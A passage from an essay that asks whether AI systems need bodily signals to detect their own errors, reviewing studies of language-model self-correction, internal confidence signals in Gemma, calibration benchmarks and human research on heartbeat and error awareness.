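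Huang and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Their scores don't quite establish this, because they measured self-correction, and a system can detect errors reasonably well and still make its answers worse. The hypothetical system from the first section had a useful error signal: it rejected 10 of its 20 wrong answers and only 4 of its 80 right ones. Suppose it replaces all 14 rejected answers, losing the 4 right ones and finding the right answer to 3 of the other 10. Its score falls from 80 to 79, and a researcher who looked only at the scores would report that reviewing did not work.

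The same paper contains evidence against the claim that comparing text with text reveals nothing about truth. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K problem nine times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.2% without any outside information. Debate among several copies of the model, using the same number of responses, reached only 83.0%. Agreement is evidence of truth when right answers coincide and wrong ones scatter, as they often do in arithmetic, but not when the same mistake turns up every time, like the wrong date that most pages have copied.

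In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and also found no convincing case in which a model improved its answers to general tasks when simply told to review them. Several apparent successes depended on a poor first attempt. In one, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, but the first instruction did not make clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues rewrote that instruction, the model's first attempts covered 81.8% of the words, and reviewing lowered coverage to 75.1%.

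According to Kamoi and colleagues, the weak point is the feedback. Models could usually improve an answer when they had a reliable account of what was wrong with it, but they could seldom produce that account themselves. Reviewing did work for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. A model that has listed politicians born in New York can take the names one at a time and ask itself where each was born. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 out of four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. A model that proposes 4 × 9 − 10 − 13 can work out that this comes to 13 and try again. (One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).)

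An answer of 13 in the Game of 24 is an error, even though nothing except the player's own calculation could contradict what the player expected. The argument's opening definition is therefore too narrow. A treasurer who adds up a column incorrectly has made a mistake before anybody spends the money, and she can find it by adding the column again. Contact with the world matters for errors about the world, but even then a system may have evidence that it is wrong before events prove it.

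### Training against checkable answers

Since those experiments, developers have turned to "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They train many of these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming problems with tests, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The program checks only the result, but an attempt in which the model goes back and fixes a mistake is more likely to end in a right answer than one in which it carries on without fixing it, so the training can strengthen the habit of checking.

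Some evidence suggests that the habit existed before this training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. Models from a range of developers, including some without special training for long reasoning, often recovered, either by openly acknowledging the error or by using the right value in a later step without comment. Silver and colleagues infer that reasoning models amplify an existing ability.

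An error that an experimenter plants may be much easier for a model to find than one it makes itself. If somebody inserts "7 × 8 = 54" into a model's working, the model probably still assigns a higher probability to 56, which is enough to produce a disagreement. When the model writes 54 itself, it may be because it assigned 54 the higher probability, in which case there is no disagreement to detect. This is the first-order problem from Fleming and Daw's model of confidence. The results show that models can repair their reasoning without outside help, but probably overstate how often models would catch their own mistakes.

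*Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), from the same month, is more pessimistic. It describes "aha moments", in which a model detects and revises a wrong step, as promising but rare, and says that reinforcement learning with outside feedback has brought progress while unaided self-correction remains weak. These claims are part of an argument against relying on natural language alone for symbolic computation, and a count of how often models missed their own errors would be better evidence.

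The penalty training that He and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, described in the last section, is a clearer example. After training, the model withheld many of its doubtful answers without an answer key, using information already inside it to pick them out. Kumaran and colleagues, among others, have looked for such internal signals directly.

### A program that fails its test

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program that checks whether a year is a leap year. The model writes one that returns "true" for every year divisible by 4. It then runs a unit test, a short program that feeds in chosen values and compares the output with the expected one. The test passes for 2023 and 2024 but fails for 1900, with a message that it expected "false" and got "true". In response, the model identifies century years as an exception and adds a rule to exclude them. Now the test fails for 2000, which was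 a leap year. The model adds a rule to include century years divisible by 400, and every test passes.

The steps are close to those of the comparator:

| Step | Reaching for a cup | Repairing the program |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Move the hand 30 cm | Run the program on 1900 |
| Expected result | Fingers meet the handle | "False" |
| Actual result | Fingers stop short | "True" |
| Difference | 4 cm | The opposite answer |
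| Correction | Move another 4 cm | Exclude century years |

This is external feedback, and it involves no body. The model has no limbs and senses nothing about its own condition. It reads a line of text that, unlike a guidebook, reports what the program did when it ran. If the program had been right, the message would have been different.

In the reach, the brain makes the prediction itself, whereas in this example a programmer wrote down the expected value. A model can also write its own tests, which is closer to what the brain does, but then the same mistaken belief may end up in both the program and the test. If the model believes that 1900 was a leap year, a program with that error will pass its test. Tests also cover only the values that somebody thought of. Without the test for 2000, the half-repaired program would have passed. Physical contact has the same weakness, since a bridge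 that holds a pedestrian may still collapse under a lorry.

Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback. They cite Chen and colleagues, whose models wrote significantly better code once the prompt included the results of running it, and Gou and colleagues, whose models used search engines and calculators. Kamoi and colleagues agree that reliable tools help, but they distinguish running code from searching. A program has to exist before anyone can run it, so running it adds information that was not available for the first attempt. A model could have searched before it answered, so comparing an unaided first answer with a revision based on a search may only show that searching helps.

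Searching is also a weaker kind of contact with the world. A model that looks up Adam Kalai's birthday finds a page that somebody wrote, so it is still comparing text with text. If the page is accurate, the model can still correct its error, because a chain of people and records connects the page to the event. Kalai himself depends on such a chain, since nobody remembers being born. His body gives him no better access to the date than a stranger has. Retrieved text also doesn't guarantee good self-monitoring. The models in *CalibraRL* were given documents and were still often wrong at high confidence.

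### Whether using a tool counts as having a body

Someone who favours embodiment can reply that the leap-year example supports their side, because running a program and reading its output amount to acting and sensing the result. They can add that the people who wrote the test, and knew which years were leap years, have bodies.

Several writers who make the argument come close to the first half of this reply. Bender and Koller consider a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They accept that unit tests in that code could give the model "partial grounding", provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They also allow that people can talk about abstract things, such as a bank account or a computer's file system. In the 2025 article, Pezzulo and colleagues say that AI without a body could also benefit from learning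 through interaction, and imagine a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. Clark mentions algorithms that place adverts and adjust to how buyers respond, and thinks that more powerful systems of this kind would begin to understand the world in a way more like ours.

If all this counts as embodiment, the word excludes very little that matters for detecting errors. It excludes a chatbot that answers from memory, without tools or replies from anyone. But a coding assistant in a data centre counts as embodied if it can run the code it writes, so the claim that error detection needs embodiment means only that it needs external feedback. A stricter definition would require a system to have limbs, sense their position or regulate its own condition. Clark has something like this in mind when he says that an AI that could act would still lack predictions about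 its own physiological state, such as hunger and thirst. But if embodiment is defined this way, the leap-year program is a counterexample, because a system with none of these features found and corrected its mistake.

The second half of the reply, that people built the tests, is true but proves less than it seems to. A schoolchild who learns the rule about century years from a teacher can still use it to spot a mistake in a calendar. Some checks also don't depend on anyone knowing the answer in advance. A program that crashes has failed even if nobody has worked out what it should have produced, and proof-checking software can reject a faulty step in a proof that no mathematician has read.

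People's involvement does set a limit where there is no test suite or other ready-made check, such as in judging whether a historical explanation is right or a piece of advice is kind. Pezzulo and colleagues warn that learning only from what people have produced may limit what a system can discover, because it cannot experiment for itself. They also consider that a large and varied enough dataset might contain every contingency that matters, making action unnecessary. They favour interaction, but they offer no experiment that decides between the two possibilities, and they acknowledge that learning by acting in the physical world remains slow, expensive and difficult for current AI.

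### Feedback for learning and feedback for detecting

The claim that errors show only in contact with the world could mean that a system needs this contact to learn to detect errors, or that it needs it every time it detects one. The evidence for these two claims is quite different. A singer, for example, may learn to hear a flat note by checking herself against a piano, and years later she can hear that she is flat with no piano in the room.

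A model does not always need contact with the world at the moment it detects an error. Models recover from planted errors within a single response, and Kamoi and colleagues found that training on a large set of examples can enable self-correction without tools. In several of the studies they reviewed, researchers trained models on more than 100,000 pieces of feedback from people or stronger models, and the models could later review new answers without such feedback.

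The argument is stronger for learning. Bender and Koller cite studies suggesting that passive exposure is not enough for children to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them but not from Mandarin television or radio. Language models, however, learn a good deal of grammar from text alone, as Bender and Koller accept. But they learn which answers are right from answer keys, test results and factual text, all of which go back to somebody's contact with the facts or to a machine that ran a program. This supports the claim that learning requires contact with the world, provided that the contact can be second-hand. That version of the claim does not require the model to have a body.

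Supporters of active inference may not accept a sharp line between the two stages. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay on language models, contrasts the separation of "training" from "runtime" in AI with work on predictive processing, which usually treats learning, predicting and acting as one continuous loop. The singer's ear keeps adjusting whenever she performs with an orchestra. Most released language models no longer change in this way. They can use a test message in the current conversation, but they won't remember it in the next one unless something saves it.

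Contact with the world matters most when the world has changed since training. Suppose a software library reverses the order of the two values that a function takes. A model that learned the old order will write the call the old way, and any confidence signal it learned in training will be high, because the answer used to be right. Reviewing the code won't help, and if the model wrote the call nine times, the results would probably agree. Running the code against a test would reveal the error at once. A person who learned last year's train timetable will likewise be confident in it until a train fails to arrive.

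## The case that no body is needed: error signals inside language models

Someone who answers a quiz question in a hurry may say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then realise the mistake a moment later. Nobody has corrected them and they have learned nothing new, but they now have an answer to compare with the question. Those who think an AI system can detect its errors without a body believe that this comparison is enough. Checking a finished answer is a different computation from producing one, so a system can reject its own answer even if it senses nothing and has nothing at stake.

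Kumaran and colleagues liken the difference to the one between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise that a friend's suggestion is wrong. In a language model, the difference arises because the network, at each token position, can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. It has only the question when it chooses the first token of its answer, but just after the answer ends it has the whole answer as well. The same network, with the same knowledge, is then solving a different problem, and the result could serve as the partly independent second signal that a system needs to overrule its own answer.

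### Asking a model whether it knows

Some of the early evidence came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was right, called P(True). They also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model can answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. A model that can reliably name capitals should have a high P(IK) for "What is the capital of Australia?" and still give the answer "Sydney" a low P(True).

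The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. P(True) also did well on a range of tasks with open-ended answers. P(IK) generalised only partly to new kinds of task, where it was less well calibrated. But it rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint for a maths problem, so it was not just a fixed estimate of a subject's difficulty.

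A model could do all this just by turning its token probabilities into stated confidence, which would give it no independent check on its answers.

### A signal at the end of the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the source of its stated confidence. They showed the model a trivia question with Gemma's own short answer, then asked it to rate its confidence with a phrase such as "Almost certain". Gemma might compute the rating only when asked, or it might evaluate every answer automatically and store the result for later use.

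To find out, they focused on the newline, the token that starts a new line directly after the answer. The request for a rating comes later in the prompt, so nothing the network computes at the newline can be a response to it.

In one test, they found the direction in which activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and pushed the newline's activations along it. Gemma's stated confidence rose or fell with the push, but the same push one token later had no effect. In another test, they replaced the newline's activations in a high-confidence trial with those from a low-confidence trial. Gemma's confidence rating dropped, even though the question and answer stayed the same. A swap between two high-confidence trials caused no such drop.

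They also examined what the stored signal contains. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the newline's activations explained 38%. Interfering with the position just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not affect the rating. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects more than the probabilities that produced the answer. All the authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, but they found much the same pattern in two models from other companies, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

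### Letting Gemma check its own answers

A month later, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this signal also supports error detection. They gave Gemma 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and used greedy decoding throughout. The experiment had three steps:

1. Gemma answered in a few words, without any reasoning, and stated its confidence in one of ten classes.
2. It received the question and its answer again and judged whether the answer was correct, replying only "Y" or "N".
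3. It received its verdict as well, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

This experiment produced the d′ of 1.67 mentioned earlier. Gemma's verdicts were informative but very lenient, since it endorsed 68% of its wrong answers as well as 98% of its right ones. In a breakdown of 1,764 wrong answers, it rejected 540. At the reported rates, it would also have rejected about 110 of some 5,460 right answers, so about five in six of its rejections were correct. About 81% of its endorsements were correct, not much better than the 75.5% it would have achieved by endorsing everything.

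Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. It changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected and 328 of the 1,224 wrong answers it had endorsed, and about a third of the new answers were right. Because greedy decoding involves no chance, Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement must come from evaluating the first answer rather than from a lucky second draw.

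However, only the first prompt forbade reasoning, and the second answers often contained some. Kamoi and colleagues found that several earlier reports of self-correction depended on a poor first attempt, and this result could have the same weakness. A useful control would have been to ask Gemma each question again, allowing it to reason but not showing it its first answer.

The scoring adds some uncertainty too. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. Its marks agreed with a simple text match on 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the second ones, which were longer. Text matching may work badly on long answers, but a gain of 3.7 points is small compared with that disagreement. The verdicts are better evidence than the second answers because Gemma had to give each verdict as a single letter.

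### What predicts the verdict

If token probabilities were Gemma's only measure of confidence, they should predict which answers it rejects. Among the wrong answers, they did not. Their AUROC for predicting which ones Gemma would flag was 0.481, no better than chance, while stated confidence reached 0.737. (A table in the appendix gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the same two predictors, which leads to the same conclusion.)

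Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes to predict the verdict from the activations at the newline, which comes before the instruction to check the answer. On wrong answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for token probabilities and stated confidence combined. They also give a lower figure, 0.892, from a plot of the probe's scores for the errors that Gemma caught and those it missed. They don't explain the difference, but both figures are well above 0.715.

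These figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict. Across all the answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. The probe therefore shows that the verdict is largely settled before the network processes the request for one, but not that Gemma has a nearly perfect error detector that it fails to report.

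The signal seems to concern the particular answer, not just the difficulty of the question. The researchers estimated P(IK) by asking Gemma each question 20 times and counting the right answers. The direction in the activations that predicted the verdict was almost at right angles to the one that predicted P(IK), so the two probes relied on different information.

Kumaran and colleagues also claim that the newline holds information about whether Gemma can correct an error. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and stated confidence and the other outward measures predicted which new answers would be right no better than chance. The newline probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614, and somewhat better in Qwen, at 0.679.

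### Removing and restoring the signal

A probe can read information that the model itself never uses. To test whether Gemma uses the newline signal, Kumaran and colleagues ran the checking step again on 1,000 questions. They replaced the tokens of each answer with averages from other trials, so that the network no longer had the actual answer to check. Its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer and left everything else damaged. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89:

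share recovered = (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 0.74.

Restoring the activations at that position alone brought back about 74% of Gemma's error detection. Restoring them at the token directly after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that token too, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

When the researchers averaged out the newline's activations and left the rest of the network intact, error detection was just as good, whichever layer they chose, possibly because the answer's last token carries a similar signal. Averaging out that token at layer 27 lowered d′ from about 1.20 to 0.82, and averaging out the newline as well lowered it to 0.31. The newline therefore seems to act as a backup, or as one of two copies.

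But the last token is also part of the answer. Damaging it may remove what Gemma is checking as well as the result of the check, and the experiment can't separate the two. The restoration test shows that the newline signal can drive the verdict, but it is less clear how much Gemma relies on that signal when nothing is damaged.

### Planted errors and harder judgements

Gemma detects another model's wrong answers more easily than its own. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers: one plausible, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma then judged each one, presented as "the candidate's answer".

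| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma endorsed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Planted, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Planted, clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's own errors occur only on questions where its recall failed, whereas the planted ones are mostly on questions it can answer. When Gemma replaced a planted answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. A model that would have answered "Canberra" can easily reject "Sydney" as Australia's capital. The results therefore don't establish that Gemma is biased towards its own answers. A fairer comparison would plant errors only on questions that Gemma got wrong.

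If missing knowledge is the explanation, it also limits which errors a network can find by checking its own answers. Recognition can succeed where recall fails, but both depend on what the network learned. If most of its training text gave the wrong date for a battle, the network will probably produce that date and then judge it correct.

Gemma also did much worse on MNLI, a standard test in which a model has to say whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Its d′ was 0.70 overall and 0.53 on the "neutral" items, the only group in which it often changed its answers. On those items, Gemma confirmed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. Its stated confidence was higher for the wrong answers it confirmed than for the right ones.

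A newline probe could still predict Gemma's verdicts on these items, with an AUROC of 0.868. A probe trained on the trivia questions scored only 0.587 here, although one trained on the sentence pairs worked well on trivia, at 0.934. If Gemma has a general error signal, it takes a partly different form in each task.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

The lead author, Kumaran, later questioned what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were simply an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

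In four models that answered without written reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted the choice better than token probabilities did, by as much as 0.26 in AUROC. It predicted correctness fairly poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Kumaran then statistically removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice but predicted correctness little better than chance. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness.

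This weakens the argument for a second signal about errors. Such a signal helps to detect errors only if it tends to be right when it disagrees with the first. In the trivia experiment, the evidence for a second signal was that stated confidence predicted Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers when token probabilities could not. But a verdict is also a decision about whether to stand by an answer, so stated confidence and the verdict might both reflect a readiness to commit that has little to do with truth. Even in that experiment, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74).

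The models still had some ability to detect their errors. On every test, each of the four non-reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. But token probabilities could explain part of this, because a model can withhold an answer simply because its probability is low. Gemma does detect some of its errors, but it is less certain how much of that ability comes from an evaluation independent of the probabilities.

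### Reading the signs from outside

Activations may also contain information about correctness that a model doesn't use in its verdicts. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a small network of about 5 million parameters, to extract it. Gnosis estimates the probability that a language model's answer is right, without changing the language model itself. It reads the activations in the model's last layer and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token position draws on each of the others. It compresses both to a fixed size, so a long answer takes no longer to judge than a short one.

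To train Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 maths problems, twice each, and 40,000 trivia questions. A program marked the answers right or wrong using answer keys. On new competition maths problems, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 for the small model Qwen3 1.7B and 0.85 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The table compares its AUROC on new trivia questions and on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, with that of two alternatives: the average probability of the answer's tokens, and a judgement by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

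| Questions and model | Token probability | Gemini as judge | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Trivia, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Gnosis beats token probability in every row, so the activations and attention maps contain information about correctness that the average probability lacks. Gnosis doesn't always beat Gemini, although Ghasemabadi and Niu say it consistently outperforms large external judges. Gemini can probably answer far more trivia questions than Qwen3 1.7B, and a judge that can answer a question correctly doesn't need clues about how the model produced its answer.

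Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after reading 40% of an answer as after reading all of it. So a system doesn't always need a finished answer to find signs of failure, contrary to what the comparison with recognition might suggest. But those early signs may reflect how hard the question is for the model rather than a particular mistake.

Gnosis is an observer attached to the language model, although Ghasemabadi and Niu call it a "self-awareness mechanism". The model never receives Gnosis's score and can't act on it. Ghasemabadi and Niu also say that Gnosis needs no external supervision, which is true only after training, because it learned from answer keys to recognize failures. The results show that a system with no body contains information about its errors, but they don't show that the system uses it.

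### How well calibrated current models are

Users of most commercial models can't read activations, so they can only ask the model how confident it is. How useful its answer is depends heavily on the task.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They included spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions about the wording of well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81, so lower scores are better. Guessing among the four options at 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875.

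Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

The volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though two models without bodies had Brier scores about as good as the volunteer's. The Brier score also rewards being right, and Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right to the volunteer's 70.5%. Someone who gets a share *a* right and always states *a* as their confidence scores a(1 − a), which is 0.143 for Gemini's accuracy and 0.208 for the volunteer's. Gemini's actual score was about 28% lower than its figure, and the volunteer's was about 50% lower. The result doesn't show that models have caught up with people, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

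Other tests show greater overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Nearly all its answers fell in this range, so its confidence did little to help a user find the 21 or so wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more.

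*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task that involved filling gaps in proofs. These were the best results, but the study found no model well calibrated. However, GPT-5.2 had an error of only 0.008 at its highest confidence level.

Calibration is far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for which Scale AI publishes calibration errors based on stated confidence. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that led ConfidenceBench. Some of this may be due to flaws in the test. According to the same article, an independent investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology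 questions could be wrong, and a model is penalized for being confident in a correct answer that is marked wrong. Even so, a model that is well calibrated on easier questions can be badly overconfident on hard ones.

Abstention is a more practical test of whether a system holds back its errors, and there are good figures on it for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it fails to get right. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version, the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the questions have changed since, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

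A model could achieve a low rate of wrong answers by declining almost every question, so the test also has a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. It avoids most overconfident errors on questions of this kind, even if Iacoboni is right that a system that faces no consequences has no intrinsic reason to avoid them.

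All these tests use questions with known answers, and a model might judge its answers well only on subjects that its training text covers thoroughly. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used unsolved problems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability of success for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its forecasts ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. Because the forecasts came before the attempts, this is closer to P(IK) than to error detection, but it suggests that a model's estimates of its own ability can be informative even on questions without known answers.

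### What a body could still add

Gemma has no limbs, no heartbeat and no internal quantity that it must keep within limits, yet its verdicts on its own answers separate the right ones from the wrong ones. This refutes the claim that no system can detect its own errors without bodily signals. The refutation rests only on the verdicts, so it holds even if Kumaran and colleagues are mistaken about the newline or underestimate the role of token probabilities. It would also hold if Gemma missed 90% of its errors instead of 68%, provided that it rejected wrong answers reliably more often than right ones. Gemma may have learned to do this from text by people with bodies, but that would not mean it needs a body of its own.

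None of these studies compared a system that had bodily signals with one that didn't, so they don't show whether such signals would improve error detection. There is certainly room for improvement, since Gemma's results included 1,224 endorsed errors. Bodily signals seem unlikely to catch mistakes about trivia, but they could well help a robot that has misjudged its grip on a glass.

Some improvement may not require any new signal. On Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, Gnosis raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87 using information already in the network. A fair test of a bodily signal would therefore have to compare it with a system that uses its existing activations well, not just one that reports its confidence badly.

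## Whether people need bodily signals to notice their mistakes

Arguments that an AI system needs a body draw heavily on people, who have bodily signals and are good at noticing some kinds of mistake. In the flanker task, for example, a person presses a button to report the middle item in a row and has to ignore misleading items on either side. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) reports that healthy people usually notice 90% or more of their errors on this task. But people also have memories, language and large brains, any of which could explain their success. To find out whether bodily signals matter, researchers have to alter them or study people who have lost them.

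Ullsperger and colleagues argued in 2010 that interoceptive awareness is a prerequisite for consciously perceiving an error. Marshall, Gentsch and Schütz-Bosbach (2018), in *The Interaction between Interoceptive and Action States*, note that several papers take this view. The claim is about conscious perception, which is narrower than error detection. A brain might register and correct a wrong movement before the person is aware of anything, so detecting an error might not require interoceptive awareness even if consciously perceiving it does.

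### The body's reaction to a mistake

A mistake sets off a mild version of the reaction to a sudden noise. The heart slows briefly, the pupils widen and the fingers sweat a little, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without deliberate control, produces these changes. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Wessel and colleagues in which the heart slowed more after errors people noticed than after errors they missed. According to *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, the anterior cingulate cortex registers nearly all errors, including unnoticed ones, but autonomic changes follow only the noticed ones.

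Brain scans link noticing errors to the insula, which helps to map the body's condition. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, 402 people had to withhold a button press on certain trials and signal any failure to do so. The insula was more active after errors they noticed than after errors they missed, but so were several other regions. According to *Roles of the Different Sub-Regions of the Insular Cortex*, Ullsperger and colleagues also linked the insula to the autonomic reaction, pointing out that the more a person's pupils widened after a noticed error, the more active the insula was.

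These findings are correlations, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomic reaction could cause error awareness, result from it or merely accompany it. For example, someone who notices a mistake may be annoyed, and annoyance can make the hands sweat. Studies of brain damage have a similar weakness. *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* (Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which people with frontal lesions or traumatic brain injuries reported fewer of their mistakes and had weaker skin responses to them, but the injury could have caused both problems separately.

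Evidence from damage to the insula itself is more suggestive. Some stroke patients don't realise that one side of their body is paralysed, and Klein and colleagues report that damage to the rear part of the insula predicts this in the first days after the stroke. But being unaware of paralysis differs from failing to notice a wrong button press, and the insula is also involved in attention and in combining information from the senses.

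Klein and colleagues favour the view that people become aware of an error once enough evidence of it has accumulated from many sources. These might include feeling torn between two responses, a finger landing somewhere unexpected, or a slowing heart. On this view, the body contributes evidence, but a person can notice an error without waiting for bodily signals if the other evidence is strong.

The body also depends on the brain for its information about most errors. The heart has no connection to the screen or the task instructions, so if it slows after wrong answers but not after right ones, the brain must already have responded differently to the two. The heart's reaction could still help by strengthening a weak error signal. But if it only repeated information the brain already had, it would add little, because Fleming and Daw's model requires a partly independent signal.

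### Changing the heartbeat and the level of arousal

In *Error-related cardiac response as information for visibility judgements*, Łukowska, Sznajder and Wierzchoń (2018) tested whether people use information from the heart to judge their own perception. Participants saw a striped patch for 16 to 64 milliseconds, followed immediately by a pattern that masked it, and said whether the stripes tilted left or right. Three seconds later, they rated how clearly they had seen the patch. The ratings were used to measure self-monitoring, because someone who monitors their perception well should give higher ratings when their answers are right.

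The first experiment only recorded the heart. Its 26 participants got about 73% of their answers right. When they reported seeing nothing, the interval between heartbeats was about 15 milliseconds longer just after a wrong answer than before the patch appeared, and about 10 milliseconds longer just after a right one. The heart then sped up, generally less after wrong answers than after right ones. This difference tended to be larger when people reported seeing the patch more clearly, but this trend was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

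In that experiment, 27 people heard heartbeats through headphones. Their own heart triggered each sound in half of the blocks, and the researchers played a recorded heartbeat in the other half. Only nine people noticed any difference. When people reported seeing nothing, the initial gap between right and wrong answers was about 9 milliseconds with their own heartbeat and less than 1 millisecond with the recorded one, too small to distinguish from zero. The recorded heartbeat therefore removed most of the information about errors from the heart's activity. If people had been relying on this information, their ratings should have become a worse guide to their accuracy, but the researchers found no significant change.

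A sample of 27 could easily miss a small effect. The ratings were slightly more informative with real heartbeats when the patch appeared for 48 milliseconds, though this could have been chance. Łukowska and colleagues also didn't record the exact timing of the false beats, so they can't tell how the sound affected the heart from one beat to the next. Still, the study was designed to find a role for the heart, and its result counts against a large one in this task.

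Allen, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *Unexpected arousal modulates the influence of sensory noise on confidence*, altered arousal instead. They asked 29 people to judge the average direction of a cloud of moving dots and rate their confidence. Just before the dots appeared, a disgusted or neutral face flashed too briefly for anyone to see consciously. The disgusted faces widened people's pupils and quickened their hearts but did not affect how well they judged the dots.

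After a neutral face, people were less confident when the dots moved in more varied directions, which is sensible because such dots are harder to judge. After a disgusted face, this difference disappeared, as people became more confident when the directions varied more and less confident when they varied less. Arousal from the disgusted face therefore changed how confident people were, but it had no significant effect on how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

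The manipulation was also indirect. A face affects the heart through the brain, so the change in confidence might have arisen in the brain while the heart and pupils changed alongside it. To show that the signal travels through the body, an experimenter would have to produce the same brain response to the face while preventing the heart and pupils from reacting.

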